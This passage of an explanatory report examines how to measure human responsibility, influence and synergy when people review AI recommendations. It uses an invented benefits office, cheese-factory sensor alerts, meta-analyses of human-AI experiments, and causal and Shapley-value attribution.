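*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) shows how far a calculated share can differ from other people's opinions in a real workplace. The study took place in an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk containers. When a sensor signals that a container is empty, the control-room operator starts a cleaning cycle. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports a container as empty while it still holds milk, and the detergent ruins the milk.

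Operators estimated that they could judge a container's state correctly 90% of the time without the sensor. But the sensor's signal is right 99.975% of the time, so even when an operator suspects a false alert, there is a 99.8% chance that the container is empty. Checking means a 15-minute delay, which costs 750 shekels if the alert is true. Cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. For an operator who suspects a false alert, the expected costs are therefore:

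- **Check the container:** 0.998 × 750 = about 748 shekels
- **Start cleaning:** 0.002 × 5,040 = about 11 shekels

The best policy is always to obey the alert. The sensor then determines everything the operator does, and the operator's share is zero.

Douer and colleagues described three hypothetical incidents to five employees. In one, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. Four of the employees held the operator fully responsible, while the fifth, the only control-room operator in the group, thought the operator bore little responsibility. In another incident, the operator went to check the alert and found that it was true. Three of the five still held the operator responsible for the delay. The researchers call these ratings anecdotal because only five people answered, but the ratings show how co-workers might blame an operator both for obeying an alert and for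 questioning it.

The researchers regard the blame as largely unjustified. Their calculation supports this view for the average alert, but less clearly for the alert in the case where 2,000 litres were ruined. The shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full container usually lasts about four hours, so this alert was much more suspicious than most. Colleagues objected that the operator could have called the supervisor, but the calculation allows only immediate cleaning or a 15-minute inspection. A share of zero may therefore partly reflect which choices the analyst included.

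### Influence without judgement

In the benefits office, neither the share nor the override rate distinguishes a useful reviewer from a harmful one. Suppose another reviewer overturns as many recommendations as the office's reviewer, 30 refusals and 20 approvals, but picks them at random. Only about seven of these 50 changes would correct an error, and the other 43 would create one, so the office would get about 86% of claims right instead of 91%. The share would still be 0.31, because the formula uses only the numbers of recommendations and final decisions.

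Other hypothetical reviewers show how weakly the share is related to good decisions.

| Reviewer | Human share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0 | 90% |
| Reverses everything | 0 | 10% |
| The office's reviewer | 0.31 | 91% |
| Makes the same numbers of changes at random | 0.31 | 86% |
| Corrects every error and changes nothing else | 0.51 | 100% |
| Decides without seeing the recommendation | 0.70 | 85% |
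| Tosses a coin for every claim | 1 | 50% |

The coin-tosser gets the highest possible share because their decisions don't depend on the AI's recommendations. The perfect reviewer gets only 0.51 because the AI is usually right, which makes correct decisions fairly easy to predict from its recommendations.

The reviewer who never sees the recommendation is a more awkward case, because the AI can't have influenced them. Their share of 0.70 assumes that they follow their first opinions from the office's trial, which disagreed with the AI on 170 claims, and that the AI had recommended refusing 60 of these. The reviewer and the AI often agree because they have read the same evidence, but the formula counts that agreement as the AI's contribution. The share therefore measures only what the person contributes beyond what can be predicted from the AI's output.

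A reviewer who reverses every recommendation has a large effect but scores zero, because they are perfectly predictable. Few reviewers do this, but some may come close on one type of claim. A reviewer who overturned 90% of the refusals involving foreign income would have the same share on those claims as one who overturned 10%. An office should therefore report override rates alongside the share.

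Apart from such cases, the share is a reasonable summary of exercised influence, meaning how much a person's choices actually changed the outcomes from what the AI alone would have produced. To learn whether those choices were good, the office also needs d' or the number of errors before and after review.

### Influence held in reserve

A reviewer can also have influence without exercising it. Suppose the office upgrades to an AI that is right on all 1,000 claims. A careful reviewer reads every file, checks the evidence and agrees each time. The AI's recommendation predicts every final decision, so the reviewer's share is zero, the same as for someone who signs without reading. But if the AI had wrongly refused a claim, the careful reviewer would have overturned the refusal.

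The office can't distinguish these two reviewers using ordinary records, so it has to change what the AI appears to recommend and see whether the reviewer's decision changes too. It could take 200 claims that it has already investigated, half of them from people entitled to the money, and randomly show the reviewer "refuse" or "approve" for each. It would not send the resulting decisions to claimants.

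The office would then compare the reviewer's refusal rates for claims marked "refuse" and claims marked "approve". Because the marks are assigned at random, the two sets should be about equally deserving, so any large difference in refusal rates shows the effect of the recommendation.

| Reviewer | Refused when marked "refuse" | Refused when marked "approve" | Difference | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
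| Vigilant | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 100% |
| Signs without reading | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |
| The office's usual reviewer | 84% | 16% | 68 points | 64% |

The last row assumes the usual reviewer still catches 30% of wrong recommendations and overturns 2.2% of right ones. The vigilant reviewer and the coin-tosser are both independent of the AI but differ in accuracy.

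If the office applied the entropy formula to this trial, the vigilant reviewer's share would rise from 0 to 1, while the reviewer who doesn't read would stay at 0. But the usual reviewer's share would also rise, from 0.31 to 0.64, without any change in how they work. Half the recommendations in the trial are wrong, so the same catch rate produces many more overrides. Shares from a trial therefore can't be compared with shares from daily work.

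So many wrong recommendations would probably also make a real reviewer suspicious. The office could instead insert a few errors into the normal flow of work and leave similar claims unaltered for comparison, although collecting enough cases would take longer.

### Measures for past decisions

All these shares are averages over many decisions. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) covers decisions that have already happened. For repeated decisions, it calculates the same average share from the records, preferably from a period in which neither the person nor the system was changing. A single decision has no distribution of outcomes from which to calculate an entropy, so the paper proposes two other measures for that case.

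One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. It compares three sets of probabilities for what is true: those based on the system's output alone (S), on the person's own evidence alone (H), and on both combined in the best way (C). The person's contribution is:

D(C, S) / [D(C, S) + D(C, H)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The person's contribution increases with the combined estimate's distance from the system's estimate, relative to its distance from the person's own.

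In the researchers' example, a system warns of an event that occurs in 20% of cases. The warning alone implies a 72% chance of the event, and the person's own observation alone implies a 1% chance. Combining the two gives 8%. The distance from this combined estimate is 0.58 for the warning and 0.16 for the observation, so the person contributed 79% of the information, even though the system is generally the better detector.

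The other measure scores how reasonable the person's action was. It divides e^U for the chosen action by e^U for the best available action, where U is the expected payoff. In the example, the expected payoff is 7.6 for ignoring the warning and −8.4 for acting on it, so ignoring it scores 1 and acting on it scores almost 0. The event turned out to be real, but ignoring the warning was still the best decision given what the person knew. The measure is useful because it avoids judging people only by results.

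The size of the reasonableness score is much less informative, because it depends on the units of the payoffs. If an analyst recorded the same payoffs in units 100 times as large, the difference between the two actions would shrink from 16 to 0.16, and acting on the warning would score 0.85 instead of almost 0, even though the decision would be the same. The score reliably identifies the best action, but an analyst can't use it to say how bad another action was without justifying the scale.

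Both measures also need a probability for the person's own evidence. In the example, this comes from a known statistical curve. For a benefits claim, someone would have to decide afterwards how strongly a payslip and a tenancy agreement pointed towards entitlement, probably already knowing the outcome. Reviewers could avoid that hindsight by recording their estimate before they see the recommendation.

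## Does the joint system decide better than the human or the AI alone?

A reviewer can change many decisions without improving them, so an evaluator also has to compare results. Researchers use the term "augmentation" for the joint system's improvement over the human alone. Synergy is harder to achieve, because the joint system has to beat whichever of the human and the AI does better alone. In the invented benefits office, reviewers without the AI are right on 85% of claims, the AI alone is right on 90%, and the two together are right on 91%, so augmentation is six percentage points and synergy is one.

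That one point is the difference between two larger numbers. The reviewer rescued 30 claims that the AI got wrong and spoiled 20 that it got right. McNemar's test shows how easily chance could produce such a split, using only the claims where the review changed the outcome:

χ² = (30 − 20)² / (30 + 20) = 2, which gives p ≈ 0.16

If reviewing made no difference on average, a split at least this uneven would occur about 16% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points, so the office can't tell whether its reviewer helps. It would need about 3,900 claims for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one point. The evidence for a gain over the human alone is much stronger. In the office's trial, reviewers who saw the recommendation corrected 90 of their first opinions and abandoned 30 that were correct, and the same test gives a p-value far below 0.001.

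In principle the two could do much better. If their errors were unrelated, someone who always picked whichever party was right would reach 98.5%. The errors they shared in the trial lower that limit to 96%. Reaching 96% would require knowing who was right in each of the 170 disagreements. The AI was right in 110 of them and the reviewer in 60, so always following the AI gives 90% and always following the reviewer gives 85%. To beat 90%, the reviewer has to overrule the AI in more cases where it is wrong than where it is right.

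### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper compared different tasks using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

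| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Joint against human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Joint against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – tasks that involve deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – tasks that involve creating | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – human better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. The loss was concentrated in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, as the benefits reviewer does. The two together did better in tasks that involve creating something, such as text or images, but that gain could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 results. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

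One set of experiments shows that whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two depends heavily on which is better alone. Participants in both tasks came from the same pool, used the same interface and had an AI that was right 73% of the time. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, an office whose AI is more accurate than its reviewers should expect human review to lower its accuracy somewhat.

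The average of −0.23 depends on which systems were studied and how they were scored. The results varied widely, and almost none of the variation came from sampling error. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, so the average mostly describes that procedure. Only three experiments assigned different parts of a task to the human and the AI in advance. They averaged a gain of 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The baseline, which is the better of the human's and the AI's solo scores, is also slightly too high, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be one that benefited from luck. The figure for augmentation is probably too high as well, since the researchers found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people.

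The experiments also predate current chatbots. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions from a standard AI test into conversations in which people could ask GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B for help. On mathematics, people with GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only 5 to 9 points when people used them. People phrased questions less clearly than the test did, which hurt GPT-4o, but they also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more of those.

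A model's solo score was therefore a poor guide to what people achieved with it. The correlation between the two across questions was about 0.45, whereas Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if people's results had simply matched the model's. The gap between solo and joint scores also depends on how evaluators test the AI alone. Many leaderboards make a model answer with a single letter. Letting it write out an answer cut the average gap from 21 points to 10. A solo test that handicaps the AI can thus make the pair appear to have synergy.

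Other procedures have produced more positive results. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research that pooled diagnoses from several people and several AI models. The mixed groups were the most accurate because people and AI made systematically different errors. With pooling, no one has to judge the AI's advice, the step that seems to go wrong in many of the other experiments. The study used only text-based cases.

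Newer work also supports the hint about creative tasks. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, players tried to find a hidden word and could see the best guess so far. Mixed groups beat both all-human and all-AI groups. But Kotalwar, Das and Rose (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, ran 1,482 sessions on data-analysis tasks and found that adding collaborators with relevant knowledge could lower performance when the team had no structure for coordinating. They simulated the humans, so the finding is better evidence about coordination than about people.

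### When can a pair beat its better member?

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out the conditions mathematically. They give each case three digits, which record whether the human's first opinion, the AI's output and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). For example, 101 means that the human was right, the AI was wrong and the final decision was right. They then define three properties:

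- **Agreement:** when the human and the AI agree, the final decision is the one they agree on.
- **Human Correction:** 101 is more common than 010. When the human's opinion prevails over the AI's, the human is usually right.
- **Algorithmic Correction:** 011 is more common than 100. When the AI's output prevails over the human's opinion, the AI is usually right.

If Agreement holds, a pair has synergy exactly when it has both Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction. If the AI is also more accurate than the human, Human Correction alone is enough. The benefits office meets all the conditions, with 30 cases against 20 for Human Correction and 90 against 30 for Algorithmic Correction.

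The proof is mostly a matter of counting cases. Under Agreement, the joint system's lead over the AI is the number of 101 cases minus the number of 010 cases, so Human Correction is another way of stating that the joint system beats the AI. The conditions can't predict whether a new arrangement will work, but they show where an existing one fails. Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven medical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. Five used a simulated AI.

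| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Doctor kept a right answer (101) | Doctor kept a wrong answer (010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
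| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Only the last three showed synergy, and they are the three in which the doctors were more accurate than the AI. This matches the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. The X-ray study has the largest gain but only 288 decisions. It also breaks the Agreement rule, because doctors changed a shared wrong answer to a right one in 10 cases and a shared right answer to a wrong one in 16.

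Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it, but their own counts suggest that doctors lost accuracy mainly by sticking to their wrong answers. In those four studies, doctors kept 85% to 91% of their initially right answers when the AI was wrong, but they also kept 59% to 84% of their initially wrong answers when the AI was right. A hospital that urged them to be more independent would probably make things worse. Committing to a first answer may have contributed to this stubbornness, so the same doctors might defer more in ordinary work.

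### Do people get a chance to learn?

Knowing when to trust an AI takes practice, and most experiments provide little. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether decisions were right. Only 10 papers included a condition with such feedback.

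| Conditions | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows suggest why explanations often help less than expected. Someone who never learns which explanations came with wrong answers can't tell a good explanation from one that is merely persuasive.

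Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is tentative. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways, and the estimate for explanations with feedback is based on 24 results. In three studies with case-by-case data, participants learned to align with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Following a better AI more closely brings a pair up to the AI's level, but the pair can exceed that level only if the person also learns where the AI fails.

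Feedback isn't always enough, either. Douer and Meyer's student inspectors got feedback after every item, but the weaker inspectors still did worse with a strong aid than the aid did alone. The benefits office could test whether feedback helps by telling a random half of its reviewers how their claims turned out, then comparing how the two halves do on later claims.

### Measuring the ability to work with an AI

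Some people may gain more from an AI than others who are equally good at the job alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimate the two abilities separately with item response theory, a method that test designers use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In a simplified version of such a model, the chances of a correct answer are:

alone: P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

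with the AI: P = 1 / (1 + e^−(κ − b))

θ is the person's ability alone, κ is their ability when working with the AI, and b is the difficulty of the question. Suppose a reviewer has a θ of 1 and a κ of 2. On claims of difficulty 0, they would be right 73% of the time alone and 88% with the AI. If the office gave them harder claims, of difficulty 1, once they had the AI, they would still score 73%, and a manager who compared raw percentages would conclude that the AI had made no difference.

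The researchers fitted their model to data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without AI. A model that treated working alone and working with AI as separate abilities predicted the answers better than a model with a single ability, by about five standard errors. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23. The most able people still performed best with AI, but the less able improved most.

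Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they measure them against people working alone, so the gains are augmentation by the definition used here. The distinction matters because *ChatBench*, which used the same two models, found that people with GPT-4o could improve greatly on mathematics and still do worse than the model alone.

People with better theory of mind, the ability to infer what others know and think, did better with AI but no better alone. According to Riedl and Weidmann, good users work out what information the AI has and lacks, and adapt what they tell it. That is plausible, but people who do this well may also differ in other ways, such as how clearly they write. Whatever the explanation, if solo and collaborative ability differ, an office that chooses reviewers by testing them without the AI may choose the wrong ones.

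### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The word "synergy" has another technical meaning, which concerns information rather than performance. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose dividing what a human (H) and an AI (A) together reveal about an outcome (Y) into four parts:

I(H, A; Y) = unique to H + unique to A + redundant + synergistic

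If the reviewer and the AI both read a payslip that settles the claim, their information is redundant. If only the reviewer can telephone the employer, what the reviewer learns is unique. Information is synergistic when it exists only in the combination. Suppose a claim's validity depends only on whether the addresses in two databases match, and the reviewer can see one database and the AI the other. They can settle the claim only by comparing the two addresses, because one address alone gives no information about it.

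Calculating the parts requires a definition of redundancy, and researchers disagree about the best one. A simple choice is the smaller of the two amounts of information that each party has alone. For an illustration, assume that half the benefits claimants are entitled and that errors are equally common on both kinds of claim. The accuracies and shared errors from the office's trial then give:

- **AI alone:** 0.53 bits about whether the claimant is entitled
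- **Reviewer alone:** 0.39 bits
- **Both together:** 0.61 bits

The redundant part is 0.39 bits, the AI's unique part is 0.14 and the synergistic part is 0.08. The reviewer's unique part is zero only because, under this definition, the less informative party's unique part is always zero. Under a definition that gave a lower redundancy, the synergistic part would be smaller by the same amount.

Yet those 0.08 bits can't improve decisions by themselves. When the reviewer and the AI agree, they are right 95% of the time, and when they disagree, the AI is right 65% of the time. The AI's answer is the best guess in both cases, so accuracy stays at 90%. The extra information changes only how confident the office should be, which is useful if the office acts on it, for example by sending the 170 disagreements to a specialist. A specialist who resolved them all correctly would raise accuracy to 96%.

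Riedl and Rosas argue that Riedl and Weidmann's data contain synergistic information. Their best evidence is that people did significantly better with the AI than without it even on questions the AI couldn't answer alone, so they can't simply have copied its answers. But a model that gets the final answer wrong may still supply a correct formula or a useful first step. Its messages then contain information about the outcome even though its solo answer contains none, and the human may be picking out information the AI already had. Riedl and Rosas also count cases where the AI prompts people to use knowledge they already had as synergy. That follows from their definition, but it is a weaker claim than most people would take "synergy" to mean.

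### Which output counts?

A joint system can look excellent on one output and ordinary on another. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't, and counted commits, the individual changes developers save. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

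The increase was much smaller at later stages of production. MIT Sloan reports that AI users started 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

Their explanation is that people remain a bottleneck in the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula for production with that elasticity and equal weights is:

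output = [½ × AI^−3 + ½ × human^−3]^(−1/3)

If the AI's contribution rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI would raise output by only 26%. The example uses invented weights, but it shows how a large increase in code can lead to a modest increase in finished software.

An organisation can relieve the bottleneck by using less human review, but this changes the joint system it is measuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company under a "2x" mandate. Developers there submit code as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague can check before they take effect. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests written by AI were as likely as others to be accepted but took about 20% longer to get from the first human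 review to acceptance. The company's human reviewers had not become faster; it kept pace by letting more pull requests skip human review. A count of pull requests would show the extra output but not the drop in human review.

The trend isn't limited to one company, although its size is uncertain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already lower than other developers' before any of the detection methods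 found AI use, so AI can't explain all of the difference between the two groups.

None of these studies can test for synergy, because none measured what the agents would have produced alone. They measure augmentation, and the gain ranges from 180% to zero depending on whether the output measured is code saved, software released or software used.

### Severity, time and recovery

Even in the benefits office, where the output is clear, accuracy leaves out much of what matters. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth including despite a lower average accuracy if they prevent rare but very costly errors, and they recommend measures that include the cost of each kind of error, the time taken and the expense. Suppose that reading a file takes 12 minutes and compare three procedures for the same 1,000 claims:

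| Procedure | Wrongly refused | Wrongly paid | Correct | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60 | 40 | 90% | 0 hours |
| Review every claim | 50 | 40 | 91% | 200 hours |
| Review recommended refusals only | 40 | 50 | 91% | 60 hours |

Reviewing every claim takes 20 hours of work for each additional correct decision. Reviewing only the refusals is equally accurate, takes less than a third of the time and leaves fewer people without money they are owed, but it results in ten more wrong payments. Accuracy is the same because the reviewer overturned as many correct approvals as wrong ones. The counts are small, so the office should repeat the comparison on more claims before it stops checking approvals.

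Rare disasters need a different kind of test. If one claim in 1,000 involves a refusal that would make someone homeless, the office's data contain about one such case, and whether the reviewer caught it will hardly affect the accuracy figure. The office would have to collect such cases deliberately and test how the AI and the reviewers handle them, separately and together.

How quickly errors are corrected can matter more than how many there are. Suppose the AI alone wrongly refuses 60 people, but an appeal restores their money after five days. They lose 300 days of support in total. If the joint system wrongly refuses only 50 people but takes 60 days to correct each case, they lose 3,000 days. Claimants would be better off with the AI alone, even though it makes more errors. An evaluator therefore needs to follow wrong decisions until someone corrects them, and to count those that are never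 corrected.

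## Who caused a particular outcome?

The reviewer's share of influence in the invented benefits office, 0.31, is an average over 1,000 claims, so it doesn't show who caused any one mistake. In 40 cases, the AI recommended refusing a claimant who was entitled to the money, the reviewer confirmed the recommendation, and the office sent the refusal. To find out who caused one of these refusals, an investigator has to work out what would have happened if the AI or the reviewer had acted differently.

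### The but-for test

Under the simplest test, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The reviewer's confirmation passes this test, because the claimant would have been paid if the reviewer had overturned the refusal.

The AI's recommendation is harder to assess, because its effect depends on what the reviewer would have done if the AI had recommended approval. In the office's trial, reviewers who saw a correct recommendation always kept a correct first opinion and changed a wrong one 82% of the time. At those rates, a correct recommendation would have prevented about 63 of the 70 errors that the reviewer missed. The true number may be lower, since claims that both the AI and the reviewer get wrong may be unusually hard. In most cases, then, the error required both the AI's wrong recommendation and the reviewer's failure to catch it.

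The but-for test fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so the test wrongly implies that Suzy's throw wasn't a cause. The same could happen in the benefits office if a separate program were going to block the claimant's payment the next day anyway. The test would then imply that neither the AI nor the reviewer caused the refusal, even though both did.

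### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern solve this problem by letting the investigator change other facts first. Roughly, an act is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in some altered version of the situation. Further conditions exclude acts like Billy's, whose rock never hit the bottle. They then measure how far the real situation was from one in which the act was decisive:

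degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

An act's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six who voted for the winner has a degree of 1. Suzy's degree is 1/2 because her throw becomes decisive only once Billy's is removed. Billy's degree is 0.

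The degree depends on the office's procedure:

| How the wrong refusal came about | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|
| AI recommends, reviewer confirms | AI 1, reviewer 1 |
| AI and two reviewers vote 2–1 to refuse | 1 for each vote to refuse, 0 for the other |
| AI and two reviewers vote 3–0 to refuse | 1/2 each |
| AI recommends, reviewer confirms, another program would have blocked payment | AI 1/2, reviewer 1/2, program 0 |

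An office could not use these numbers to divide a compensation bill because they are not shares. In the first row, they add up to 2.

They also depend on what the investigator includes in the model. Chockler and Halpern show that if the model records only who threw a rock, Billy counts as a cause too. To exclude him, the model also has to record whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, an office that logs only which programs were set to refuse the claim would wrongly give the payment block some responsibility.

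Chockler and Halpern's measure fits people's judgements fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. The measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each player's count was from the right answer. But people's sense of what is normal also affects what they call a cause, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition that accounts for this. If the reviewer nearly always confirms and the AI seldom errs, people may single out the AI's error as the cause, even though the reviewer's confirmation was also necessary.

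### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, does produce shares. It imagines the parties joining one at a time, records how much each adds to the outcome, and averages over every possible order. If the wrong refusal counts as 1 and needs both acts, the calculation is short:

| Order | AI adds | Reviewer adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI joins first | 0 | 1 |
| Reviewer joins first | 1 | 0 |
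| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each party gets one half whether the reviewer had four seconds or an hour to look at the file. The formula uses only the combinations of acts that produce the refusal, and those are the same in both cases.

*It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) restates the four requirements that only the Shapley value meets. A rule must distribute the whole amount, give nothing to a party that adds nothing, treat parties that add the same amount equally, and give each party the same total whether it scores two results separately or together. When two acts are both necessary, full distribution and equal treatment are enough to require an even split. Anyone who thinks the hurried reviewer deserves less than half has to change what the formula divides or give up one of these requirements.

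The even split also makes responsibility easy to dilute. If the office starts requiring a manager's signature on every refusal, the AI, the reviewer and the manager each get one third. The reviewer's share falls although their work hasn't changed, and the manager may be signing without reading. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the reviewer's degree of responsibility would still be 1.

Doron-Arad and Mossel focus mainly on credit for good work, where they find a different problem. Suppose the AI drafts an excellent letter to a claimant, and the reviewer can send it or replace it with a worse one of their own. The Shapley value gives the reviewer no credit for sending the AI's letter and full credit for sending the worse one, so an employer who rewarded reviewers this way would encourage them to ignore good drafts. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that other rules meeting similar fairness requirements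 have the same flaw.

### Sequences of decisions

A claim in the benefits office involves one recommendation and one decision, but in longer tasks an early action changes what everyone does afterwards. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) examines this with a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts it or chooses another. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

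In one simulated case, the treatment failed. At step 10, the clinician had followed the AI's recommendation to use mechanical ventilation. The researchers estimate that if the clinician had overridden it and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

The override would have helped by changing the patient's condition directly and by changing what the AI recommended and the clinician did in later rounds. To separate these effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues add an artificial version of the case in which the patient still receives the original treatment at step 10, but the clinician and the AI then act as they would have after the override.

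| Treatment at step 10 | Later actions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0% |
| Original | As they would have been after the override | 37.4% |
| Override | As they would have been after the override | 82% |

The change in later actions alone raises the chance of success by 37.4 percentage points, about 46% of the total effect. The remaining 44.6 points, about 54%, come from the change in the patient's state.

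The researchers then use the Shapley value to split the first part between the clinician and the AI. Their figures imply that about 26% of the total effect runs through the AI's later actions and 19% through the clinician's. They couldn't measure the two effects separately and add them, because in a test on 8,728 alternative actions that sum differed from the joint effect by up to 95%.

The split between actions and state depends partly on which is changed first. Suppose a patient would recover only if the treatment at step 10 and the later actions both changed. Changing the later actions alone would achieve nothing, so this method would credit the whole effect to the patient's state. An analyst who changed the treatment first would credit the whole effect to the later actions. The 46% and 54% are therefore one reasonable way to divide the effect, and another method could give different figures.

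The clinician's figure can also be low because they trusted the AI, even if they could have overridden it. When the researchers made the simulated clinician trust the AI more, less of the effect ran through the clinician's later actions, and with complete trust none of it did.

A second experiment is closer to the benefits office case. A language model told two software agents which objects to pick up and where to deliver them. Forcing the model to name a different object had the same total effect as forcing the agent to pick up that object against instructions. But the model couldn't move anything itself, so its entire effect depended on how the agent responded, much as the benefits AI's effect depends on how the reviewer responds.

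### Assumptions that nobody can check

All these figures depend on what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment, which nobody can observe. Even unlimited data on other patients would not settle it. Suppose half of patients survive with drug A and 60% survive with drug B. A patient takes drug A and dies. If B saves everyone A saves, the chance that B would have saved this patient is 20%. If B saves everyone A fails to save, the chance is 100%. Both possibilities fit the survival rates.

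Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between such possibilities by making two assumptions. The first is that the random influences on different events are independent. For the second, which they call noise monotonicity, they rank the possible outcomes and assume that luck that leads to a higher-ranked outcome under one treatment never leads to a lower-ranked one under another. In the example of the two drugs, these assumptions give the 20% answer.

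The researchers repeated their main sepsis tests with five other rankings and reached similar conclusions. The general pattern therefore doesn't depend on one particular ranking, but noise monotonicity could still be false. They suggest reporting a range when the assumption is doubtful. For the patient who took drug A, that range would be 20% to 100%, which may be too wide to settle a dispute about blame.

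### What each party could have known or prevented

Causal measures can't distinguish a careless reviewer from one who had no chance to notice the error. Chockler and Halpern address this with a separate measure, the degree of blame. A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

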